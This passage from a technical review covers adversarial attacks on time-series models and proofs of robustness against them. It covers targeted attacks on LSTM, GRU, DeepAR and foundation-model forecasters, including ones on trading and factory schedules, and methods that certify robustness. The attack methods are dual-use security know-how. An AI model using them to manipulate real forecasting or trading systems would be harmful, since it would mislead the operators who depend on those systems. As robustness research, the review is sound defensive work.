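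Wang and colleagues call this a grey-box attack, but it requires more than knowledge of the architecture. *TSFool* (2022), the longer version of their paper, explains that the automaton needs an output at every step. The attacker can get these outputs through queries if the victim model returns them or accepts shorter sequences. If the model reads a fixed number of steps and returns only one output, the attacker needs its hidden states and output function, which are white-box knowledge.

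On LSTMs for ten public datasets, TSFool had an average success rate of 87.76 per cent, compared with 83.53 per cent for the best of nine other attacks and 76.84 per cent for PGD. These appear to be untargeted rates. The attack supports targets, but the default setting in the published code, FlaAI's *TSFool*, is untargeted, and a target makes no difference on the six datasets with only two classes. A targeted version would also need a sequence that the network already misclassifies as the target class, because the altered sequence tends to get the same label as the misclassified one. If the network never mistakes "standing" for "walking", the attack has no sequence to move towards.

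The comparison favours TSFool because it perturbs only sequences that the network classifies correctly, while the other attacks perturb the whole test set. On a two-class electrocardiogram dataset, the LSTM's accuracy was 74 per cent, and three of the other attacks had success rates of exactly 74 per cent. They probably flipped every prediction, which corrected the 26 per cent that were originally wrong. If so, 74 per cent was the score for flipping every prediction in the test set, while TSFool could score 100 per cent by flipping every prediction it attacked.

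Wang and colleagues also ran the other attacks on the sequences that TSFool had selected:

| Attack | Success rate | Perturbation relative to input range | Time per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSFool | 87.76% | 4.63% | 0.02 s |
| Auto-Attack (a combination of gradient attacks) | 84.29% | 45.10% | 0.17 s |
| HopSkipJump (uses only output labels) | 83.22% | 5.19% | 6.54 s |
| PGD | 81.01% | 45.12% | 0.17 s |

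TSFool now leads only slightly in success rate. Its clearer advantages are that it makes much smaller perturbations than the gradient attacks and runs much faster than HopSkipJump. The gradient attacks were not slow, however, which weakens the paper's argument that unrolling a recurrent network is inefficient. The series had at most 150 steps, so the time spent unrolling could matter more for longer ones.

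### Searching for influential time steps

*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents BlackTreeS, a targeted attack that uses only the victim model's predictions. It estimates the gradient by slightly changing an input value and measuring the effect on the loss for the target class.

Many black-box attacks save queries by changing all the values at once in random directions, but the resulting gradient estimate can be misleading when a network multiplies values together, as gates do. For the function x_1 · x_2 at (3, 1), the true gradient is (1, 3). Raising x_1 and lowering x_2 by the same small amount gives an estimate of (−2, 2), which has the wrong sign for x_1. Averaging over many random directions corrects the error but takes more queries. Changing one value at a time gives the right gradient, but a sequence of 315 steps with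 three values each would need 945 queries for a single gradient.

BlackTreeS searches for the time steps that most affect the model's loss. It divides the sequence into regions, shifts all the values in each region slightly and keeps the 20 regions with the largest effect. It splits these into smaller regions and repeats the test until it reaches single time steps. It estimates the gradient value by value only at those steps. If the updated sequence doesn't produce the target label, it searches again.

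On UWave, a dataset with eight classes and 88 test signals, the targeted success rates with ε = 0.3 were:

| Attack | Access | Bidirectional recurrent network | LSTM | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Parameters | 22.7% | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Transfer from a substitute | Predictions | 2.3% | 6.8% | 33.0% |
| AutoZOOM (random directions) | Predictions | 18.2% | 19.3% | 100% |
| BlackTreeS | Predictions | 26.1% | 27.3% | 100% |

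BlackTreeS had the highest success rate on both recurrent networks but still failed on nearly three quarters of the signals. On the LSTM, it succeeded on only seven more signals than AutoZOOM (24 against 17), but its altered signals were much harder to detect. A detector caught 6.8 per cent of them, compared with 90.9 per cent of AutoZOOM's.

PGD uses exact gradients, yet it also did much worse on the recurrent networks than on the convolutional one. The inaccurate gradient estimates that Ding and colleagues blame therefore can't fully explain the low success rates on recurrent networks. PGD also can't have found the best perturbations, since an attacker with the parameters could run BlackTreeS too. The low rates may therefore reflect weak attacks as well as robust networks.

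Transfer attacks were far less successful here than in Joe and colleagues' study. On the bidirectional network, they reached the target for only two signals, about a tenth of PGD's rate. Joe and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's architecture, while the substitute model here was trained on the victim's predictions without knowledge of its architecture.

### Editing the timing of handwriting

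An attacker can also change the timing of a sequence. Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, attack networks that read handwriting as a series of pen positions. Adding noise to the positions makes the strokes visibly shaky, so their attack deletes some points and inserts others.

In each round, the attack deletes the point that most supports the current label and inserts a new one halfway between two neighbouring points that matter little, so the number of points stays the same. It stops when the label changes or it reaches a limit on rounds.

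The usual perturbation bound is a poor measure of such edits. For example, suppose a pen moves along a line through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Deleting 2 and inserting 4.5 gives 0, 1, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. The drawn line is identical, but the third and fourth entries have each changed by 1, a full step of the pen. A bound that allowed this would also allow large distortions of the shape.

Tamura and colleagues computed the edits on a convolutional network and tried them once on a bidirectional LSTM, without any feedback from it. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy in per cent:

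| Characters | No attack | PGD | Timing edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.8 | 95.1 | 70.2 |
| Capital letters | 97.7 | 92.5 | 60.3 |
| Small letters | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.7 |
| Chinese characters (3,755 classes) | 96.5 | 89.7 | 53.6 |

The timing edits transferred much better than PGD's perturbations, although PGD had done more damage to the convolutional network on the digits. Some characters changed class after a single deletion and insertion. Repeated deletions can still cut corners off a stroke. Tamura and colleagues did not test whether people find the results natural, leaving that to future work.

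The attack is untargeted, so these accuracies don't show whether an attacker could choose the character the model predicts. The kind of edit affects which wrong answer the model gives. A "2" tended to become a "4" under timing edits but a "7" under gradient attacks, which move the points. The better kind of edit for a targeted attack might therefore depend on the label the attacker wants.

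## What targeted attacks did to forecasting models

Early attacks on forecasting models borrowed methods from image classification and replaced the classification loss with the mean squared error. Su and colleagues cite Mode and Hoque, whose untargeted attacks raised the errors of convolutional networks, LSTMs and GRUs in this way. Few studies have tried targeted attacks, which aim to make a recurrent model forecast values the attacker chooses. Heinrich and colleagues ran the most detailed of these studies, using wind power forecasts.

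### Wind power

The recurrent models under attack were ten LSTMs, one for each of ten Australian wind farms. In each model, an encoder LSTM reads the farm's power output over the past 12 hours and passes its state to a decoder LSTM. The decoder predicts power for each of the next eight hours in turn, using that hour's wind speed forecast and its own prediction for the previous hour. Because the wind speeds are forecasts, the attacker can see all eight before choosing a perturbation, which wouldn't be possible with a live stream.

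For comparison, Heinrich and colleagues attacked eight convolutional networks (CNNs) that predict wind power for all of Germany from weather maps. The networks have the same design but were trained on data from different periods. In both cases, the attacker ran 100 steps of PGD and could change each wind speed by at most 0.15 on standardised data, or about 0.5 metres per second.

These are the average scores for the four target shapes. DRS measures resistance to being moved towards the target, PRS measures resistance to damage, and TARS combines the two. A score of 1 means the attack failed.

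| Target | LSTM: DRS | LSTM: PRS | LSTM: TARS | CNN: DRS | CNN: PRS | CNN: TARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Falling | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Constant | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Zigzag | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The attacks hardly changed the LSTMs' forecasts. Inverting the DRS formula suggests that they removed only about 9 to 12 per cent of the distance to the target, though this estimate is rough because the published figures are averages of a nonlinear function. The attacks moved the CNNs' forecasts almost wherever the attacker wanted. For at least three quarters of them, TARS was below 0.0000005, so the attack either cut the distance to the target or multiplied the error by a factor of more than 15.

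The CNNs' forecasts matched the zigzag target at least as closely as the other three shapes, even though the zigzag was unrealistic. The zigzag attack also did the least damage of the four, with a PRS of 0.22.

The other kinds of attack also affected the CNNs much more than the LSTMs. When the attacker aimed to keep the forecast within a range, TARS was 0.78 to 0.84 for the LSTMs and 0.01 to 0.10 for the CNNs. Untargeted attacks raised the LSTMs' average error from 12.90 to 15.30 per cent of installed capacity, and the CNNs' from 5.24 to 46.18 per cent. PRS penalises accurate models, and the CNNs were more accurate before the attack, but the difference between an increase of 41 percentage points and one of 2.4 is far too large for that to explain.

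### Does recurrence explain the difference?

It would be easy to conclude that recurrent forecasters resist targeted attacks. The experiment can't support this, because the two kinds of model differ in much more than recurrence:

| | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts power for | one wind farm | all of Germany |
| Wind speeds read for each forecast hour | 1 | 5 maps of 100 × 85 points, or 42,500 |
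| Other inputs | 12 hours of past power, which the attacker couldn't change | none |
| Network | one layer of 32 units in the encoder and one in the decoder | ResNet-34, a deep image network |
| Error without an attack | 12.90% | 5.24% |

Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs is the cause. To see how much this could matter, suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of 42,500 wind speeds, half with a weight of 0.0001 and half with −0.0001. If every wind speed rises by 0.15, the output doesn't change. If the attacker instead raises the speeds with positive weights and lowers the others by the same amount, the output rises by 42,500 × 0.0001 × 0.15 = 0.64, more than half of the full range from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, and noise did leave the CNNs' average error almost unchanged (5.22 per cent). In the attack that Heinrich and colleagues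 illustrate, the perturbation also raises some wind speeds on the map and lowers others. An attacker who can change only one wind speed per hour can't raise some speeds and lower others within the same hour.

The attacker also had no access to the encoder's inputs, so the attack did not change the decoder's initial state, which carries the LSTM's memory of the past 12 hours. An attacker who could falsify the farm's power readings as well might do better.

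The bound also limits the result. Heinrich and colleagues chose it so that, on the power curve of a common turbine, the altered wind could never change the power by more than 10 per cent of the turbine's maximum. The forecasts of a model that had learned this curve perfectly would change by at most 0.1 in any hour. If the target were 0.4 away throughout, the forecasts would still be at least 0.3 away after the best possible attack, and the DRS would be at least 0.72. So the LSTMs' high scores are about what one would expect from a model that responds to wind as a turbine does.

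In an example from Heinrich and colleagues, an LSTM forecast came close to the target only at a bound of 3.0, or roughly 10 metres per second. At that bound, the altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the power forecast. The attacker had in effect supplied different weather data, and the model's forecast was reasonable for those data. The attacker controlled the output, but this was hardly an adversarial attack in the usual sense of a small change with a disproportionate effect.

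A fairer test would train an LSTM and a CNN on the same wind series, or give an LSTM the weather maps. The closest test is by Ding and colleagues, who found that PGD reached the target label much less often on an LSTM time-series classifier than on a CNN with the same data and bound. This suggests some difference between the architectures, though part of the gap may come from the attack.

### Share prices and household electricity

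Govindarajulu and colleagues report that targeted attacks worked on their LSTMs, which forecast Google's opening share price and a household's hourly power use. Their plots show forecasts moving up, down or to a cap, as intended. The table gives their Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for PGD with ε = 0.1, the largest gap between the distributions of forecast errors before and after the attack:

| Goal | Share price | Household power |
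|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.676 | 0.704 |
| Down | 0.708 | 0.572 |
| Cap | 0.113 | 0.120 |
| Up, within a time window | 0.137 | 0.152 |
| Down, within a time window | 0.157 | 0.140 |
| Cap, within a time window | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| Untargeted | 0.959 | 1.000 |

The targeted attacks produce lower errors than the untargeted ones, but these errors measure distance from the true values, not from the attacker's target. They also don't depend on the direction of the attack, and pushing the share price forecast up gives almost the same error as pushing it down.

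The values for time windows are very low because those attacks change only about a fifth of the forecast errors. The windows cover 50 of the roughly 250 steps plotted, and the statistics probably cover the same 250 steps, since every household figure is a multiple of 1/250. Changing a fifth of the errors can't raise the statistic much above 0.2, however large the changes are. Dividing 0.137 by 0.2 gives 0.69, close to the 0.676 for pushing the whole series up, so the errors within the window changed about as much as they did in that attack. An operator who checked the window separately would find the attack no stealthier than the one on the whole series.

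Judging roughly from the share price plot, the upward attack moved the forecast in the right direction but left it well short of the target, which was double the original forecast. Prices in the plot are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0 on the normalised scale, so the target would be about 1.2 or higher, but the attacked forecasts all fit on a scale that ends near 1.0.

If an attacker raised the last opening price by 0.1, the forecast of a model that repeated that price would also rise by 0.1, so the movement in the forecasts does not necessarily reveal a weakness of LSTMs. The share price LSTM's ordinary error was only 0.040, so a shift of 0.1 is enough to change its error distribution a great deal.

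### When the forecast is a distribution

Some recurrent forecasters output a probability distribution instead of a single value. DeepAR, an LSTM included in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next value. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from that distribution, feeds it back as the next input and repeats. Each run produces one possible future, and the forecast is the average over many runs.

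In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) showed how to steer the expected value of a forecast. The attacker picks a quantity, such as the electricity use 18 hours ahead, and a target for its expected value, then minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the distance between the expected value and the target. The gradient is hard to compute because a random draw has no derivative with respect to the input, so backpropagation stops at the first sampled value.

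They compare two ways round this. The score-function estimator leaves the draws alone and asks how the perturbation changes their probability. It averages

χ(y) · ∇ log q(y | x + δ)

over the sampled futures y, where χ(y) is the quantity under attack and q the probability density that the model assigns to y. The reparametrisation estimator writes each draw as

y_i = μ(h_i) + η_i · σ(h_i),

where η_i is standard random noise that doesn't depend on the input. The attacker draws the noise first and holds it fixed. Every sampled value is then an ordinary function of the input, and the gradient can pass through μ and σ, through the value fed back into the network, and so on through all the steps. This works for Gaussian distributions and others defined by a location and a scale, but mixtures of several distributions need a more complicated method.

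A one-step example shows why the choice of estimator matters. Suppose the forecast is y = x + η, where x = 10 and η is standard normal noise. The average forecast then rises by 1 for every unit of x. With reparametrisation, each sample gives a derivative of exactly 1. The score-function estimator averages (10 + η) · η, which also has a mean of 1 but has a standard deviation of about 10. With 50 samples, the number Dang-Nhu and colleagues used, the estimate still has a standard error of about 1.4 and has the wrong sign about a quarter of the time.

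Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked an electricity forecasting model, a DeepAR with three LSTM layers that takes 168 hourly values and predicts the next 24. The attacks aimed to move the forecast for hour 18 to 50 per cent above or below its original value. With reparametrisation and a perturbation norm of 0.8, the median forecast rose by about 15 per cent in the upward attack and fell by 20 per cent in the downward one. The typical attack therefore covered about three tenths of the distance to the high target and two fifths of the distance to the low one. They attributed this asymmetry to the dataset because they did not see it on share prices.

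For share prices, at least, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared relative changes. If the electricity test uses the same measure, 0.8 corresponds to changing each of the 168 readings by about 6 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent would then be more than three times the change in any one reading, which would be clearer evidence of amplification than either of the previous two studies gives for an LSTM.

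The attacked forecasts stayed close to the original forecasts for the first few hours and drifted away later, so a check of only those first hours would miss the attack. The loss covered only hour 18, so it did not reward earlier changes. The model also feeds its own outputs back in as inputs, which gives a small early shift time to grow.

### Trades and factory schedules

Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked an LSTM that reads 241 daily share prices and predicts the next ten. They turned its forecasts into three labels: "buy" if the expected return was clearly above the market average, "sell" if it was clearly below, and "uncertain" otherwise. They then tried to turn "buy" and "uncertain" forecasts into "sell", and "sell" and "uncertain" forecasts into "buy". In one version of the test, about 80 per cent of attacks succeeded with a perturbation norm of 0.1, or 0.6 per cent per price if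 spread evenly. They report very similar success in the other version.

This rate is high partly because the attack only has to move the expected return to the other side of the average, and the attacker aimed just 3 percentage points beyond it. Under Heinrich and colleagues' classification, the attack is semi-targeted because any return on the right side counts as a success.

The same study also measures the effect on trading profit, using a strategy that buys the ten shares with the highest predicted ten-day return and sells short the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy gained 9.55 per thousand over each period. A perturbation with a norm of 0.016, or about 0.1 per cent per price, was enough to turn the gain into a loss. But the attacker set each target by reversing the true future return around the average, and so already knew which shares would rise. This is a worst case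 for the trader, and an attacker without that knowledge would probably cause smaller losses.

An attacker can avoid this assumption by reversing the model's own forecast. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, do this for factories that shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. Their victim is a CNN that predicts the next day's prices, so it isn't recurrent. If μ is the day's average predicted price, the target is

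y^a_t = μ − 3(y_t − μ).

Predicted prices of 40, 60 and 80 become targets of 120, 60 and 0, so the most expensive hour looks the cheapest. A factory that runs only in the cheapest hour would make the same mistake with an attacked forecast of 61, 60 and 59, even though that forecast is far from the targets. The targeted mean squared error hardly matters for this purpose, because the factory's decision depends on the order of the hours by price.

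When the perturbations were small enough to be hard to notice, flexible production kept about 90 per cent of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the harm depended more on the direction of a perturbation than on its size. They recommend building the factory's scheduling problem into the attack.

### Foundation models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of targeted attacks on forecasting models, using six time-series foundation models, which learn from large collections of data and then forecast new series without further training. All six use transformer-style encoder or decoder designs. Some feed their own forecasts back in, as DeepAR does, but none relies on a recurrent hidden state.

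The score, called relative error deviation, is the share of the distance to the target that the attack removed. The table shows four of the models under PGD and under SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random directions and keeps the changes that help the attack. The figures are averages over eight datasets and sixteen perturbation limits.

| Model | Halve forecast: PGD | Halve forecast: SimBA | Flip sign: PGD | Flip sign: SimBA | Shift last quarter: PGD | Shift last quarter: SimBA |
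|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.697 | 0.607 | 0.578 | 0.418 | 0.294 | −0.100 |
| Moirai | 0.595 | 0.159 | 0.475 | 0.178 | 0.013 | −0.364 |
| TimeMoE | −0.131 | 0.599 | 0.225 | 0.416 | −3.755 | −0.899 |
| UniTS | −0.757 | −0.397 | 0.447 | 0.137 | −6.162 | −5.066 |

TimesFM was the easiest of the three models to steer toward a target. When the target changed the whole forecast, PGD removed 58 to 80 per cent of the distance between forecast and target, and it worked best when the target was a steady drift. Untargeted attacks also raised TimesFM's error the most, by a factor of up to about 50. The other two models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, convert numbers into discrete bins, which blocks gradients. SimBA removed 37 to 69 per cent of the distance on TabPFN-TS and almost none on Chronos.

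A score of −6.162 means that the attacked forecast ended up about seven times as far from the target as the original one. An attacker can always score 0 by leaving the input alone, so a negative score means that the search went wrong. Keeping the best perturbation found so far, with no perturbation as one of the options, would have prevented this. When the goal was to halve TimeMoE's forecasts, SimBA removed 60 per cent of the distance to the target, so the model is less robust than it looks under PGD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's internal routing disrupts the gradients, which PGD relies on.

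They also conclude that changing part of a forecast is harder than changing all of it, because the models smooth over local changes. The score may exaggerate the difficulty. When the target differs from the forecast only in the last quarter, the starting distance between them is small. Any disturbance in the other three quarters counts against the attack, and dividing by the small starting distance magnifies the failure.

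Raising the limit on perturbation size stopped helping targeted attacks after a point and sometimes made them worse. A larger limit still allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best achievable result can't get worse, and these declines also suggest a problem with the search. Zhang and colleagues set the limit in an unusual way, multiplying ε by the variance of the input. Unless they standardise each series first, the size of the allowed changes relative to the series depends on its units. A series with a standard deviation of 10 has a variance of 100, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 2.5 standard deviations. In units a hundred times larger, the same series has a variance of 0.01, and the same ε allows changes of only 0.025 standard deviations.

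### A state-space forecaster

State-space models are the recurrent alternative to these transformers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* covers only untargeted attacks on a forecaster called SpaceTime, but some of the results are also relevant to steering. The attacker is limited by a detector rather than a fixed ε, and the attack stops before it would raise an alarm. The average error rose nearly sixfold on road traffic, but only from 379.1 to 380.3 on daily births in the United States.

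One of its attacks comes close to being targeted. It needs no gradients and multiplies all the readings by a constant, chosen from the alarm threshold and the size of the true future values. Because the forecaster is roughly linear for small changes, its forecasts grow or shrink in proportion. On the births data this raised the error to 922.4, against 379.5 for PGD with the same kind of detector, but PGD achieved almost nothing there, so it is a weak baseline. An attacker who wants forecasts 10 per cent higher could try raising every reading by 10 per cent.

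The paper also analyses a simplified SpaceTime model without nonlinear parts. Its forecast is y = Hu, where u is the vector of past readings and H is a fixed matrix. The largest change in the forecast that a perturbation of Euclidean norm 1 can cause equals the largest singular value of H. This value can grow exponentially with the number of past readings if the encoder is unstable, and with the forecast horizon if the decoder's feedback loop is unstable.

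The smaller singular values also matter to a targeted attacker, though the paper does not make this point. Suppose a two-hour forecast has an H with 5 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A perturbation of length 1 can move the first hour's forecast by 5, which is severe damage, but moving the second hour's forecast by 1 requires a perturbation of length 10.

The size of the decoder's state also limits which forecasts an attacker can produce. In the simplified model, past readings affect the forecast only through that state. If it holds two numbers, an attacker can vary a ten-step forecast in only two independent ways, and generally can't produce a freely chosen zigzag at any ε. In the paper's own test, the untargeted error was 4.04, 4.10 and 4.11 for states of two, three and six numbers. The damage hardly changed, even though the maximum number of independent ways to vary the forecast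 tripled.

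## What defences and proofs say about attacks that fail

A successful targeted attack proves that the network's output can be steered to the attacker's target, but a failed one proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. For example, BlackTreeS reached more targets than PGD on the same LSTM.

To show that every attack must fail, a defender needs a proof that covers all perturbations within the bound. Researchers call this certification. For the three-step network h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and a bound of 0.1, the proof only requires tracking the lowest and highest possible state:

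| Step | Lowest state | Highest state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.35 | 0.5 × 1.1 + 1.1 = 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.5 × 1.35 + 0.9 = 1.575 | 0.5 × 1.65 + 1.1 = 1.925 |

Whatever the attacker does, y_3 stays between 1.575 and 1.925, so it cannot reach the target of 2 and the squared error cannot fall below (2 − 1.925)² = 0.0056. The signed gradient step reached exactly this error, so no attack can do better. In larger networks, there is usually a wide gap between the error an attack reaches and the proven lower bound.

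### From a proof to a limit on the score

For a classifier, the defender calculates a range for each class's score. Suppose that, over all allowed perturbations, the wristband's GRU can produce these scores:

| Class | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standing (current label) | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Sitting | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Walking | 0.4 | 1.5 |

"Sitting" might score higher than "standing", so the defender can't prove that the label will stay the same. But the network can't choose "walking", because the highest score for "walking" is below the lowest score for "standing". An attack that targets "walking" will therefore fail, even though an untargeted attack might succeed.

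*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), the first method to certify LSTMs and GRUs, calculates both targeted and untargeted guarantees. For each target class, it searches for the largest ε at which the true class still provably scores higher than the target. The untargeted guarantee is the smallest of these values. A proof against any change of label therefore rules out every targeted change, but a proof against one target doesn't rule out a change to another class.

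With one label per step, such proofs put a ceiling on TASR. If they rule out the target label at 12 of 48 hours, TASR can't exceed 0.75. For a regressor whose output at step t must lie between l_t and u_t, they put a floor under TMSE:

TMSE ≥ (1/L) Σ_t d_t², where d_t = max{l_t − y^a_t, y^a_t − u_t, 0}.

The attacker may not be able to reach all these limits at once, because the best perturbation for one step can rule out the best one for another. In the three-step network, 0.9 is a possible value of y_1 and 1.65 is a possible value of y_2. But if y_1 is 0.9, y_2 can't exceed 0.45 + 1.1 = 1.55.

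### Why the bounds loosen with length

Tracking a separate interval for each number in the state discards the relationships between the numbers. If two entries both equal x_1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent, so with a bound of 0.1 it allows a difference of up to 0.2.

In a recurrent network, this error can grow at every step. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give an example in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* where the state is two numbers. Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85 per cent of its length, so the effect of any perturbation fades. But the intervals for the two numbers form an upright square, which has to be 1.41 times as wide to contain a copy of itself rotated by 45 degrees. The intervals therefore grow by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2 per step. With ε = 0.01, the true state never moves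 by more than 0.05, but after 48 steps the intervals allow each number to move by about 158.

The three-step network avoids this problem because its state is a single number. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals also lose no precision from step to step when each number in the state has its own non-negative multiplier that doesn't depend on the state, as in Mamba, though calculating the multipliers can still lose precision. In LSTMs and GRUs, by contrast, the gates depend on the previous state and the recurrent weights mix its entries. Xie and Alanwar construct a two-unit LSTM in which the true effect of a perturbation stays proportional to ε, but the interval for the hidden state eventually covers at least 0.94 of a possible range of 2, however small ε is.

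POPQORN keeps some of the relationships by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. It replaces each curve, such as tanh, with one straight line above it and another below. It uses planes instead of lines where an LSTM multiplies a gate by another quantity. It then works backwards from the output to the inputs, much like backpropagation. It repeats the calculation for different values of ε to find the largest one it can certify.

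Ko and colleagues tested this on LSTMs with 32 hidden units that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, called frames. The perturbation could change every frame. The last column is calculated from the average bounds they report:

| Frames | Largest ε proved safe | Smallest ε at which their attack succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
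| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

With 14 frames, neither the proof nor the attack shows what happens at ε = 0.1. Going from 4 to 14 frames halves the proved value, but the attack then needs a larger perturbation, so the longer networks may be no easier to attack and the proofs may just be less precise. The calculation is also slow, taking about four hours for 1,000 images with 4 frames and a day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors.

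The same loss of precision makes it harder to tell which inputs are most sensitive. *POPQORN* also certifies changes to a single point of a pen stroke, and it could certify larger changes to points near the end. Ko and colleagues attribute this to early points having more effect on the overall shape. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), which certifies considerably larger perturbations than POPQORN, also finds smaller safe bounds for early frames. But a proof about an early frame has to cover more recurrent steps, so its bound would be smaller even if all frames mattered equally.

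Xie and Alanwar's tests suggest how large this effect can be. They changed one word of a film review and measured the largest change they could certify as harmless. When they used intervals on LSTMs and GRUs, moving the word 16 steps away from the output cut the certified change to about 0.01 per cent of its original value or less. A more precise method, which uses shapes called zonotopes to record how quantities vary together, kept at least a tenth of the original value for most reviews, at 128 steps on the GRUs and 512 on the LSTMs. Most of the drop therefore came from the intervals, not the networks.

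### State-space models

On Mamba, intervals start out very loose but don't collapse in this way. Xie and Alanwar found that, on ordinarily trained models whose multipliers are non-negative, the intervals overstated the effect of tiny perturbations by a factor of about 500 to 178,000. This factor hardly changed with the length of the text.

When attackers make realistic changes by replacing words with synonyms, none of the ordinarily trained models' predictions could be certified, and attacks changed about half of them. The share of predictions that no such attack could change is therefore between 0 and about 50 per cent.

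Training can make a network easier to certify. Xie and Alanwar trained a simplified GRU, whose gates depend only on the current input, to keep its intervals narrow. It classified 83.7 per cent of reviews correctly, and they certified 72.2 per cent against synonym changes, even when a passage was repeated any number of times before the review. But they also limited the network's memory to about 512 words, and when 4,096 neutral words followed a review, the network retained no detectable information about it. A network that forgets old inputs is harder to attack through them, but is unsuitable for tasks that depend on them.

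Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove a limit for a single number in the state of a Mamba-type model. At each step, this number moves part of the way towards a value c_t, which depends on the input. Suppose that c_t always lies between −M and M in the attacked run, and that the attacker can change it by at most η. The input also sets a timescale, which determines how far the state moves, and the attacker can change this by at most a factor of e^ρ. If both runs start from the same state within that range, the attacked and original states never differ by more than

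η + 2M(e^ρ − 1),

however long the sequence. With M = 1, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.26. They also construct sequences for which the difference approaches 0.15, so no limit based on the same three quantities could be much lower.

The limit is much less useful for a complete Mamba block, which combines many such numbers with other layers. In small models trained on financial order data, the certified limit on the change in a block's output was more than 100,000 times as large as any change that gradient attacks found. If an attack moved the output by 0.001, for example, the certified limit would still be more than 100, and the floor under TMSE would be zero for any realistic target. The gradient search nearly reached the best known value for a single number, so most of the gap probably comes from adding up worst cases that can't occur together.

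### One frame or every frame

A proof also gives no guarantee against perturbations it doesn't cover. In the three-step network, an attacker who may change only one input can move y_3 by at most 0.1, but one who may change all three can move it by 0.175. A guarantee that covers only single-input changes would therefore give false security against the second attacker.

*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) certifies text classifiers against changes to every word at once. The attacker may shift each number in each word's embedding by up to ε, which stands in for replacing words. The paper describes POPQORN as a defence against one-frame attacks, although POPQORN's formulas and its main test on digits cover changes to all frames.

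To tighten the bounds, RNN-Guard calculates a zonotope and a simple box for each set of possible values and keeps only their overlap. It can also train a network to keep its worst certified loss low. These are the results for an LSTM with 32 hidden units on two-class film reviews, with ε = 0.03. All figures are percentages of test reviews:

| Training | Correct without attack | Correct under PGD | Correct under a stronger attack | Certified |
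|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.24 | 44.70 | 30.32 | 0.41 |
| On PGD examples | 75.95 | 62.14 | 46.89 | 0.65 |
| RNN-Guard | 73.94 | 67.61 | 56.80 | 65.29 |

The stronger attack automatically searches for a combination of attack algorithm, loss function and settings that works against each defence. The LSTM trained on PGD examples looks fairly robust under PGD, but its accuracy falls another 15 percentage points under the stronger attack, and the proofs cover almost none of its predictions. For a simple recurrent network trained the same way, accuracy fell from 67.00 per cent under PGD to 29.54 per cent under the stronger attack.

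The last row of the table can't be right as it stands. If proofs guarantee that 65.29 per cent of predictions are correct under every allowed perturbation, no attack within the bound can reduce accuracy to 56.80 per cent. The simple recurrent network has the same problem, with 49.82 per cent certified and only 29.54 per cent correct under attack. Either some of the proofs are wrong, or the stronger attack made changes that the proofs don't cover, in which case the table also exaggerates how much that attack improves on PGD.

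When the attacker replaces words, the number of altered texts is finite but quickly becomes too large to check one by one. If each of 20 words has one possible substitute, there are more than a million versions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a method called ARC that stores the hidden state for each shared beginning, so the LSTM doesn't have to process the same words again for every version.

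### Guarantees for a stream of any length

A defender may care less about any single prediction than about the average over a long stream. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, prove a limit on how much an attack can change this average. The model may use only the last w items of the stream, and it adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each item before making a prediction. If the perturbations have an average Euclidean length of at most ε per item, average accuracy can't fall by more than

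w · erf(ε / (2√2 · σ)),

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1. The length of the stream doesn't appear in the formula.

With w = 2, σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, accuracy can fall by at most 20 percentage points. With w = 10, the limit is 99 points, which is almost no guarantee. The perturbation is also very small. Each item in the speech test has 4,000 values, so a perturbation of length 0.1 spread evenly changes each value by only 0.0016.

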